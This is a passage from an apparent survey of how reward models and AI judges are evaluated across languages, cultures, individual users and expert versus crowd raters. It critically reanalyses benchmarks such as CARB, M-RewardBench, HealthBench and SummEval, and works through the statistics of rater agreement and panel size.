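Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench (2025) mainly by translating RewardBench. It has about 2,870 items on chat, safety and reasoning, each in 23 languages, and a separate test of translation. The labels come from the English originals, so a Japanese item has the same right answer as the English one. This is reasonable for a math problem, where a reward model that picks the correct solution in English and the wrong one in Japanese is worse at judging answers in Japanese.

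M-RewardBench doesn't test an evaluator's knowledge of Japan, for example, because its questions weren't written with Japan in mind. It doesn't measure Japanese users' preferences either, because nobody asked them. PPE's multilingual votes do record preferences, but if an evaluator scores differently in two languages, the cause could be how well it reads each language or a difference in the voters' tastes.

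### CARB: knowledge of ten cultures

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second question with a benchmark called CARB, which has 8,576 items in ten languages. As in most of RewardBench 2, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Items | Where the prompts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 2,080 | Two collections of facts about customs and etiquette |
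| Values | 2,496 | The World Values Survey, an international opinion survey |
| Language | 2,000 | Idioms from language-learning sites and existing datasets |
| Safety | 2,000 | Datasets of toxic text in several languages |

GPT-4o turned the collected facts into questions and translated English material into the other languages, and three students corrected the results. To produce right answers, the researchers gave a strong model each prompt with a reference text about the relevant culture. They used a model that compares meanings to check each answer against the reference, and regenerated any that differed too much. For wrong answers, they supplied a reference about another culture, so a question about China might come with a text about the same topic in Mexico. They discarded wrong answers that resembled the correct reference.

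These are the scores, in percent, of the two leading judges and two leading reward models:

| Language | Qwen3-235B (judge) | GPT-4.1 (judge) | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4 | 85.3 | 78.1 | 75.3 |
| Chinese | 81.4 | 78.3 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| Thai | 79.8 | 78.4 | 73.6 | 68.6 |
| Vietnamese | 78.4 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 64.3 |
| Japanese | 78.1 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 73.6 |
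| Russian | 78.0 | 76.9 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| Korean | 76.4 | 77.5 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Spanish | 72.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| English | 71.5 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| Arabic | 69.9 | 70.4 | 67.6 | 66.9 |
| All items | 76.5 | 75.9 | 73.0 | 71.0 |

Seven of the ten best evaluators were AI judges. Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluators do better in languages with more training data, but both judges in the table scored higher in Thai than in English.

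The mix of items probably explains part of the difference between languages. Values were the hardest domain, while scores on safety clustered around 80%. English, Spanish and Arabic each cover two or three countries and have twice as many items on values as the other languages. An evaluator that scored 55% on values and 80% on everything else in every language would score 74% in Thai but only about 70% in English. The ten best evaluators did have their lowest average scores in these three languages, so the table is weak evidence about which cultures evaluators know best.

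Lower scores on CARB than on M-RewardBench don't show that culture is harder for evaluators than language. On Arabic, Chinese and Japanese items, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B averaged 90.1% on M-RewardBench and 72.6% on CARB. But M-RewardBench uses pairs of responses and CARB uses sets of four, and that difference alone could explain a drop of this size.

### Does CARB measure cultural knowledge?

CARB uses each language as a proxy for one culture. Its Arabic items draw on Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, and its Spanish items on Spain and Mexico, but the published scores combine the countries within each language. An evaluator that was accurate on items from Spain and inaccurate on items from Mexico could get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

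The wrong answers may also be too easy to spot. An answer based on a text about Mexico may contain details that don't fit a question about China, so an evaluator can reject it without knowing which of two plausible Chinese customs is real. Filtering out prompts that two weak models could already answer correctly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

CARB's questions about values draw on the World Values Survey, which records how opinions vary within each country, but CARB's format allows only one right answer and can't represent that variation. For example, the researchers treat as correct an answer that describes Chinese people as collectivist, and they test evaluators with an altered version that calls them individualist. An evaluator that rejected both generalizations would get no credit.

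Some language items have a similar difficulty. One English prompt asks how to decline a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. The right answer ends with "I'd love to join another time", and a wrong one ends with "maybe I can join next time". Judges did worse than reward models on English language items. The researchers suggest that judges can't detect such fine distinctions, but many native speakers would probably see no meaningful difference between these endings.

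Students checked 200 items per culture, about 23% of the total, using the reference texts and machine back-translations. They could therefore confirm that an answer matched its reference, but they weren't reporting what members of the culture prefer. The paper's main text puts their agreement with one another at over 80%, but its appendix gives 81% on whether the wrong answers were false and 72% on whether the right answers were culturally appropriate.

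### Surface cues

An evaluator could also score well by reacting to words like "Chinese" or to the language of an answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 everyday-knowledge items in each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and changed the right answers in four ways. One change replaced the central cultural idea, such as collectivism with individualism. The others removed explicit mentions of the culture, translated the answer into another language, or rephrased it. A good evaluator should react strongly to the first change and weakly to the rest.

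Only one of five reward models and two of five judges did so. The others, which had lower CARB scores, reacted more to the superficial changes. This is a useful warning about weak evaluators, but two of those changes are not purely superficial. An answer in Spanish to a question in Chinese is often worse, and removing the name of a culture can make an answer vague. The researchers acknowledge both points.

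For judges, the study measured how likely the model was to write the answer itself, instead of asking it for a verdict. On CARB, this likelihood and the model's verdicts had a correlation between 0.53 and 0.69, so a judge might respond differently when asked directly.

### Does CARB predict results better than M-RewardBench?

The researchers first tested whether CARB scores predict how well reward models do at best-of-N selection. Twenty reward models each chose among 16 answers from four chatbots, on three multilingual tests of cultural and regional knowledge. Across the 12 combinations of chatbot and test, the rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose averaged 0.66 for CARB and 0.27 for M-RewardBench.

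The real gap between CARB and M-RewardBench is probably smaller. The paper ranks reward models by the quality of the answers they choose and compares that ranking with each benchmark's. The answer-quality ranking should be the same in both comparisons, but it differs. For one chatbot and test, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks 7th of 20 in the comparison with CARB and last in the one with M-RewardBench. Using the ranks from the CARB comparison for both benchmarks raises M-RewardBench's average correlation to 0.49.

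The second experiment used 17 reward models to train one chatbot with reinforcement learning. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results and M-RewardBench scores for less than 10%. Much of this difference comes from a single reward model, which scored 66% on CARB but 31% on M-RewardBench. The 31% is far below chance, which suggests a fault in the run. Without that model, M-RewardBench accounts for 35% of the variation on one test of the trained chatbot and 23% on the other, while CARB still accounts for about two thirds on both.

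CARB therefore seems to be a better guide than M-RewardBench to performance on cultural questions, though by less than the published figures suggest. Retraining a judge also shows that the two benchmarks measure different things. After training on the researchers' mix of data, RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B improved from 54.6% to 75.5% on CARB, but only from 77.8% to 79.2% on M-RewardBench. Since about 45% of that mix came from the process that produced CARB, the judge may partly have learned to spot answers based on the wrong reference.

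### Whose opinions do reward models favor?

The third question is whether an evaluator predicts what a particular group prefers. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, approaches it with opinion surveys. One source is OpinionQA, which contains answers from 60 groups of Americans to 493 questions from the Pew Research Center. The other is PRISM. Yang gave seven reward models each question with each possible answer and converted the scores into a distribution of opinions. If $r(q,c)$ is the score for answer $c$ to question $q$, the model's share for that answer is

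$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

This conversion is called a softmax. With two answers it is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula.

Yang then measured how far this distribution was from a group's answers. For ordered answers, such as a scale from "not at all" to "very much", she used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much opinion would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. With $N$ possible answers and a distance of $W$,

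$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

averaged over all questions. If people split 50, 30 and 20 percent over three ordered answers and the model gives 30, 30 and 40, then 20% of opinion has to move two steps. $W$ is 0.4 and alignment is 0.8. For PRISM, where the answers have no order, Yang used a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance.

Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM, alignment with respondents overall ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for Pythia-7B. But on OpinionQA, the seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They aligned most closely with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Yang considers this consistency the more worrying result, since developers couldn't avoid it by switching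 to another of these models.

### What a softmax over rewards can show

Alignment depends heavily on how far apart a model's scores are, which training on comparisons only loosely determines. In the 50–30–20 example, a reward model that gives all three answers the same score has an alignment of 0.85. A model that correctly scores the most popular answer 4.6 points above the others gets only 0.67, because it assigns that answer 98%. Dividing the second model's scores by ten would raise its alignment to 0.93 without changing any ranking. Pythia-7B's high alignment may therefore mean only that its scores are close together.

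The ranking of groups has a related problem. Suppose two groups favor the same one of three answers, but one splits 40–30–30 and the other 80–10–10. A model that scores all answers equally has an alignment of 0.95 with the first group and 0.65 with the second. Any reward model whose scores lie close together will look more aligned with groups whose members disagree among themselves. If people with strong political views agree with one another more than others do, they will rank low even if the reward models aren't biased against them. Comparing the reward models with one that always gives equal scores would show how much of the pattern remains after accounting for this effect.

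Holding an opinion is also different from preferring a chatbot answer that agrees with it. Someone may oppose a policy and still want a chatbot to explain both sides of it. The seven reward models learned from comparisons of chatbot answers, but survey answers can't show which chatbot answer such a person would choose. The study is therefore better evidence that reward models treat opinions unequally than that they serve some groups badly.

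### Who the raters are

A direct test needs preferences from people whose backgrounds are known. In PRISM, 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked with 21 language models about topics they chose themselves, and scored the answers. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) points out that each person rated only their own conversation. If Brazilian participants give lower scores than German ones, they may be stricter, or they may have asked harder questions.

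HUMAINE (2026) collected comparisons of 28 chatbots from 23,404 participants in 22 demographic groups, but only in the United States and Britain. Preferences differed more by age than by any other demographic characteristic, and some chatbots' ranks changed considerably between age groups. The study used these comparisons to rank chatbots, but researchers could use the same kind of data to test whether a reward model or AI judge predicts the preferences of younger and older people equally well.

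Parrish and colleagues worked with teams in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, who wrote prompts about their own laws, religions and customs. Each prompt combines a short text with a picture, and the collection has 6,448 prompts in eight languages, including translations. Three raters with experience of the place judged each answer in a sample separately for safety and cultural appropriateness. For example, encouraging someone to give a clock as a gift can be safe but culturally inappropriate. Encouraging someone to take an e-cigarette to Singapore is unsafe, because importing one is illegal there.

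Agreement between the local raters varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with any number of raters, was above 0.9 for Bangladesh and Singapore and between 0.35 and 0.65 for Taiwan, Pakistan and India. For Korean raters, it was above 0.9 on English prompts and about 0.5 on Korean ones. A commercial provider supplied the raters for the English prompts, while nine of the project's own researchers, most of them graduate students, rated the Korean ones. Because the raters differed, the gap doesn't necessarily mean that subtleties get lost in English.

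Local raters also aren't necessarily representative. All eight Hindi and Tamil raters in India were Hindu. The Singapore team had Malay and Tamil groups but no Chinese group, although most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent. The labels can show whether an answer offended these raters, but not how many people in their countries would agree.

The project's automated judge, a panel of language models, missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people found in answers from the chatbots with low violation rates. Parrish and colleagues therefore recommend using the judge for sorting and analysis, not as a replacement for local raters.

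### How much does belonging to a group explain?

Differences between groups can be real and still say little about individuals. Saakyan and colleagues measured this in eight datasets in which people had judged whether content was safe, offensive or otherwise harmful. In simplified form, their model of a rating is

$$\text{rating} = \text{average} + \text{group} + \text{rater} + \text{item} + \text{error}.$$

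The rater term captures how strict a person is in general, and the item term captures how harmful an item seems to everybody. If groups explain strictness, adding the group term should reduce the remaining differences between raters.

Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained 5.25% of the variance between raters on average. Cultural zones, which group countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, explained 5.08%. In PRISM, demographics explained 2.7% and cultural zones 1.4%. In six of the eight datasets, culture improved the predictions even after the model accounted for demographics. But about 95% of the variance remained unexplained, so knowing a stranger's cultural zone would reduce the typical error in predicting their strictness by only about 2.5%.

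These figures are for safety ratings, and the share could be different for preferences between chatbot answers. They also measure only how strict each group is overall. If two cultures are equally strict but object to different things, the group term is zero, even though an evaluator trained on one culture's ratings would often fail in the other.

Saakyan and colleagues looked for such cases by dividing countries into four groups, based on whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets they could test, there were roughly 10% of items that the majority in one group probably considered unsafe and the majorities in the other groups considered safe. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church, but none of the eight from secular,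 self-expressive countries did.

The 10% figure is uncertain because the method allows groups of as few as three raters. Suppose two groups of three see an item, and every rater in both has a 30% chance of calling it unsafe. The method would flag about 17% of such items by chance. Most of the datasets have more raters per item, which makes false alarms rarer. With a stricter threshold, the rate fell to about 3%.

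Language models couldn't reliably replace the missing raters. The researchers fine-tuned two models and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict which groups would find an item unsafe. On the one dataset with ratings from all four groups, the models didn't consistently beat a rule that always answered "unsafe". A judge told to answer like someone from a given culture should therefore be tested against people from that culture, and pass, before anyone relies on it.

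### From groups to individuals

Because people within a group differ so much, some researchers test whether evaluators can predict what one person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. The source dataset lists the points each user hoped an answer would cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them.

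Human annotators rated the preferred answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, and the rejected ones about 1.5. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote all the answers, was also the best evaluator. It picked the preferred answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the topic, compared with 67% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Having written the answers may have helped Gemini recognize which ones were meant to satisfy a user.

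The scores don't measure how well evaluators adapt to a person, because by default the evaluators saw nothing about the user. Ma and colleagues withheld the user's past questions because ordinary reward models aren't trained to use them, and adding them made the results worse. Without this information, an evaluator can only predict what most people asking the question would want. These predictions beat 50% partly because the users' preferences overlap with common ones, and partly because the rejected answers were slightly worse in general. On questions about society, annotators rated the preferred answers 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30.

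A stricter test would present the same two answers for two users who prefer opposite answers. An evaluator that ignored the user would then be right exactly half the time, so any higher score would have to come from using information about the user. Reward models built for personalization did no better than general ones on the existing test, but they had only one question per user to learn from.

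When a person has rated several answers, a simple correction is to compare the ratings with the evaluator's predictions and adjust for the difference. With few ratings, much of that difference is chance, so a sensible correction uses only part of it:

$$\text{correction} = \frac{n}{n+k} \times \text{average difference}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of ratings, and $k$ is the variance of the noise in one rating divided by the variance between raters. Suppose $k$ is 4 and a user's ratings average 0.8 points below the predictions. The evaluator should lower its predictions for that user by 0.4 points after four ratings and by 0.72 after 36. Four ratings would halve the remaining variance in the user's strictness, while knowing the user's cultural zone removed about a twentieth of it.

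This correction improves predicted scores but not predicted choices, because lowering both answers' scores by the same amount doesn't change which is higher. To predict choices, an evaluator has to learn which qualities, such as brevity or warmth, the person values more or less than other people do. That requires a separate estimate for each quality, and therefore more data from each person.

### How to combine groups into one score

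After testing an evaluator on several groups, researchers usually want a single figure. They can weight groups by their share of the population, count them equally, or report the group with the lowest score. CARB's published scores are enough to show that these three rules can choose three different evaluators. Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's users write in English and the rest are divided evenly among the other nine languages:

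| Evaluator | Weighted by users | All languages equal | Lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | **75.3** | 71.0 | 64.3 (Vietnamese) |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.3 | **76.9** | 69.9 (Arabic) |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1 | 76.2 | **70.4** (Arabic) |

INF-ORM wins under the first rule because it is the best in English. It would serve Vietnamese users much worse than Qwen3-235B would, but they make up only about 3% of the users in this example.

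Weighting results by population estimates how often the evaluator will be right for a randomly chosen user, but it requires choosing a population. HUMAINE adjusts its results to census figures for the United States and Britain, which suits a claim about the public, but a developer may care more about its actual users. The weights should be chosen deliberately. CARB's overall score weights each language by its number of items, so English, Spanish and Arabic count for more only because they cover more countries. Parrish and colleagues weight the six places separately when they combine scores, since Singapore supplied 3,000 of the 6,448 prompts and would otherwise dominate.

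Equal weighting gives small groups as much influence on the result as large ones, but the result also depends on how researchers define the groups, and there is no neutral way to do that. If CARB counted countries instead of languages, Arabic would count three times and Thai once.

The lowest group score is the right figure for a developer who has promised a minimum standard to everyone, but it is also the most affected by chance. In Arabic, GPT-4.1 leads Qwen3-235B by half a percentage point on 992 items, which is too little to show that GPT-4.1 is better. The problem gets worse with many small groups. If an evaluator is right 70% of the time for each of 20 groups, and researchers test it on 100 pairs per group, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 61%.

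A low score can also mean that the members of a group disagree with one another. If they split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a perfect evaluator can match only 60% of their votes. If another group split 90 to 10, an evaluator that scored 70% there would be 20 points below the maximum, and would serve that group worse than one that scored 59% in the divided group. Ranking groups by how far the evaluator falls below the maximum accounts for this disagreement, but it requires several raters per pair from every group, which few datasets have. Only eight of the 1,062 candidate records that Saakyan and colleagues found in their search for safety datasets reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from.

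## Does it matter whether the raters are experts?

Raters also differ in what they know, and how much this matters depends on what they are judging. If someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot for a week of dinners, a dietitian can check whether the menu suddenly adds a lot of vitamin K, which weakens the drug's effect. But the dietitian has no special authority on whether the dinners sound appetizing to the person who will eat them. Judging whether the menu is useful can draw on what both people know. A dietitian may know which plans patients tend to abandon, but only the user knows how much time they have to cook.

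Expert judgment is the better standard for accuracy and safety, while users' judgment is the better standard for taste. Users can't replace experts on accuracy because they often miss errors in fluent answers. But in many benchmarks, raters choose only which answer is better overall, and a dietitian and a patient can disagree about that without either being wrong.

### Dietitians and psychologists in 2024

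Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The experts compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo to 25 prompts in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Ten lay users per field later did the same task. The table shows how often they agreed on which answer was better overall:

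| Comparison | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |

The judge agreed with lay users more than with experts, and the written reasons suggest why. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. The judge often missed such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred short answers that wouldn't overwhelm a client. The experts have real authority on whether an answer is harmful in this way, but clients could say for themselves which answer they found clearer.

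Each field had only 25 prompts, so each prompt is worth four percentage points. All the judge's figures are multiples of four, which suggests that the researchers compared it with one combined verdict per prompt. If so, telling the judge to act as an expert made it agree on just one more prompt in each field, and the gap between experts and lay users in dietetics is only four prompts.

### HealthBench and its physicians

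OpenAI's HealthBench has a much larger test of its grader, the model that decides whether a chatbot's answer meets each criterion in a medical rubric. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 such decisions, covering 34 general criteria on matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing information. In most cases, two physicians checked the same criterion for the same answer.

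The test compares the grader's verdicts with the physicians' using macro F1. For the label "met", let precision $P$ be the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician shares, and recall $R$ the share of the physician's "met" labels that the grader also gives. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Like kappa, it gives a low score to a grader that always picks the more common label. A grader that always said "met" would match about 77% of the physicians' labels but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

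GPT-4.1, the original grader, scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, ran the test with a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698. Physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues on the same cases. Both graders therefore agreed with a physician about as well as another physician did.

Matching physicians is a modest standard, because physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas's figures imply a kappa of about 0.38 between two physicians. Two graders that match physicians equally well can also score the same model differently. On the full benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave the chatbot model gpt-oss-120b 53.0%, while Gemma gave it 59.9%. On the general criteria alone, Gemma was stricter, giving it 84.2% against GPT-4.1's 90.6%. Gemma's higher overall score came from criteria written for individual conversations. The physicians' labels don't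 cover those criteria, so the test can't show which grader is right about them.

A few unusually strict physicians don't explain the disagreement. Differences in general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate. What the prompt left out mattered more. Borgohain and Mariathas used tags from a separate panel of physicians to sort the prompts:

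| Type of prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical evidence uncertain | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians can agree that the evidence is uncertain and that a chatbot should say so. But if a prompt omits details such as the patient's age or other medicines, physicians may make different assumptions about them, as the raters did with the egg question. Fuller prompts should therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

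*MeditronFO* also compares Gemma, as a judge, with clinicians on whole answers. Two hundred clinicians reviewed 1,325 pairs of medical answers and could call a tie. They were unanimous on only 576 pairs (43%). Over all the pairs, an individual clinician matched the most common verdict of the other clinicians 58.0% of the time, and Gemma matched it 61.6% of the time. On the unanimous pairs, Gemma agreed with the clinicians about 77% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model in general, agreed with them only 65.5% of the time.

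### Crowd workers, experts and judges

Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, are cheaper than experts, but their ratings can be a poor substitute. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts in summarization and five crowd workers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers had two models score the same summaries and measured agreement with the experts' median using Krippendorff's alpha. The last column compares each expert with the median of the other two:

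| Criterion | Crowd workers | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Factual consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

On coherence and relevance, the crowd workers' scores were almost unrelated to the experts' scores, while both judges agreed with the experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other. The crowd workers also gave similar scores on all four criteria, as if they were rating one general impression. The experts and the judges distinguished between the criteria, though in different ways.

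Fluency was the exception. The experts' median score was 5, the maximum, for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma matched the experts' score on only 13% of summaries and Qwen on 25%, usually because they scored lower. The judges were instructed to look for capitalization errors, and every summary is in lower case, which the experts apparently ignored. Both judges still ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30, so much of the negative alpha comes from harsher scoring. Harsher scoring may also explain much of the crowd's alpha of −0.35 on factual consistency, where the experts gave mostly high scores and the crowd's most common score was 4. It is a less likely explanation for coherence, because the experts' scores varied much more there.

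*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text classification. Language models agreed with the original human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with each other, on both easy and difficult tasks. Crowd workers consistently agreed less with the original annotators.

Emotional support is a harder case, because users know best whether a reply comforted them, but a clinician may notice that it encouraged a harmful belief. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies on three qualities: Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The experts agreed with each other at kappas of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, respectively, while pairs of lay raters reached only 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 on a related measure. Averaging the lay ratings removed some of the noise and brought their agreement with the experts' average to between 0.41 and 0.53. Two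 AI judges agreed with the experts' average more closely, at 0.63 to 0.72.

Some of the remaining difference between experts and crowd workers is about what counts as support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examines replies that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Because one crowd worker was enough for a conversation to be counted, the 48% isn't the share of crowd workers who misread these replies.

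### Experts agree on facts more than on overall quality

Experts can agree almost perfectly when they check answers against specific requirements. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, raters decided whether an answer met particular factual, numerical and structural requirements. They agreed with one another 99.8% of the time, and an automated rater agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Agreement was lower in *GDPval* (2025), where experts compared whole pieces of work from their own occupation. Even after spending over an hour on the average comparison, they agreed only 71% of the time, and an automated grader matched them 66% of the time. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and formats, so the type of question doesn't explain the whole gap.

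Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tested a GPT-5.5 judge on research reports that an AI system had written. They recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and assigned five of them to compare each of ten pairs of reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

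The test is too small to show that the judge is better than an expert. The judge's 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The published figures also imply that a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched only 72% to 78% of the votes. The paper relies on this judge for most of its evidence about quality. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work.

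In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model score business proposals the way individual experts did. Three language researchers and six people from the IT industry had rated the proposals on criteria such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B matched the expert's score 2% to 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Fine-tuning on a few of each expert's ratings raised this range to between 22% and 46%.

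The experts' explanations of how they scored were surprisingly unhelpful. The researchers also tried model editing, which changes a small part of a model to add new information. When they added an expert's stated criteria to basic facts about the expert's background, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts. Experts may rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, and their criteria may be partly rationalizations because they wrote them after scoring the proposals.

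Across the editing experiments, the model matched experts 36% of the time on technical validity and 4% on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that some criteria are harder because they require outside knowledge or value judgments. But the model reached 34% on market size, which also seems to need outside knowledge. The 4% on innovativeness is worse than random guessing on a ten-point scale, so the model was probably using scores that the experts rarely gave, as the judges did for fluency.

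About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The reported percentages are exact multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been tiny. But if experts change their minds this often, an evaluator that perfectly copied an expert's old scores would disagree with many of that expert's new ones.

### What a benchmark should record about its raters

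A benchmark should describe its raters' qualifications in enough detail for others to check whether they fit the task. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowd workers 69.0%. Local students with training in the subject were right 80.8% of the time, although English wasn't their first language. Specialty can matter too, though Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty. They had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

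The time raters spend affects what they can check. A dietitian who glances at the warfarin patient's menu may judge its tone and layout but miss the vitamin K. If the benchmark records only that a dietitian chose the answer, its users can't tell whether the dietitian checked the menu carefully or only glanced at it.

Access to sources can sometimes make up for a lack of expertise. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers, neither with specialized legal training, checked a model's answers to legal questions against official answers and the relevant documents. They reached a kappa of 0.88. An AI judge agreed with the human ratings 88.3% of the time, and in nearly all of its errors it rejected answers that people accepted. Reference documents are less useful for deciding which of two correct answers gives better advice.

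Finally, a benchmark should say whether raters discussed or revised their answers before the labels were final. SummEval's experts initially had an alpha of 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49, which shows that raters can agree with each other without being good judges. A second, corrective round raised the experts' figure to 0.71. Such a round can fix real mistakes, such as a false claim that only one rater noticed. It can also lead raters to defer to a confident colleague, and readers can't tell from the final label which happened.

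Training raters together doesn't always produce strong agreement. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, in which they practiced applying the scale the same way, their kappas were still between 0.45 and 0.64. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking the written guidelines for gaps before calibration, so that experts don't spend expensive hours finding unclear instructions.

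Removing unusual raters also raises agreement, but higher agreement alone doesn't justify removing them. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts assessed whether documents about AI systems complied with regulation, and their alpha was 0.651. One expert tended to score about 0.9 points low and another about 0.6 points high. Without these two, alpha rose to 0.786. They may have misunderstood the scale or held legal views that other lawyers share.

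The safest procedure is to collect independent ratings first, then let experts discuss their disagreements, and publish both sets of labels. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), for example, seven Korean lawyers worked on the same 300 legal issues in two groups that weren't allowed to communicate. Publishing the first ratings also makes comparisons with AI judges fairer. If SummEval had kept only its revised ratings, a judge working alone would be measured against an alpha of 0.71, although the experts had reached only 0.41 before the corrective round.

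## How much human data is needed, and when can a judge replace raters?

A panel of careful raters can still choose the wrong majority label by chance. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and researchers ask three people at random. The chance that B wins the vote is

$$0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.352,$$

or about 35%. With 25 raters it is still about 15%. The table shows how often panels of different sizes choose the less popular answer:

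| Split in the population | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 43% | 41% | 31% |
| 60–40 | 35% | 32% | 15% |
| 70–30 | 22% | 16% | 2% |
| 90–10 | 3% | 1% | almost 0% |

Three raters are enough when people strongly prefer one answer in a pair, but not when preferences are close. Lowering the risk that most raters pick the less popular answer to 5% would take about 65 raters for a 60–40 split and about 270 for a 55–45 split. Few benchmarks can afford that many, so an evaluator that always picks the more popular answer will still lose points on close pairs.

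Observed preference shares are noisy too. If a share $q$ of people prefer A and $m$ random raters vote, the observed share $\hat q$ has variance $q(1-q)/m$. For a pair that splits people 60–40, the typical error is 28 percentage points with three raters, 15 with ten, and 10 with 25, as in Infinity-Chat.

This noise adds $q(1-q)/m$ to the expected squared gap between an evaluator's probability and the observed share, which makes evaluators look worse calibrated than they are. With three raters per pair, an evaluator that correctly assigns 70% to 70–30 pairs will have an average squared gap of 0.07, as if it were off by 26 points each time. Researchers with at least two raters per pair can estimate the noise for each pair as $\hat q(1-\hat q)/(m-1)$ and subtract the average. For the best judge in *Judging with Confidence*, noise can explain at most 0.025 of the squared error of 0.076, so the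 judge itself was typically off by at least 23 points.

### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

When raters disagree, no evaluator can match all of them. On a pair that splits 70 to 30, a judge that picks the more popular answer matches a random rater 70% of the time. Two random raters match if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one, so they match $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, of the time. More generally, if a share $q$ of people prefer the popular answer,

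$$\text{ideal judge} = q, \qquad \text{two raters} = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

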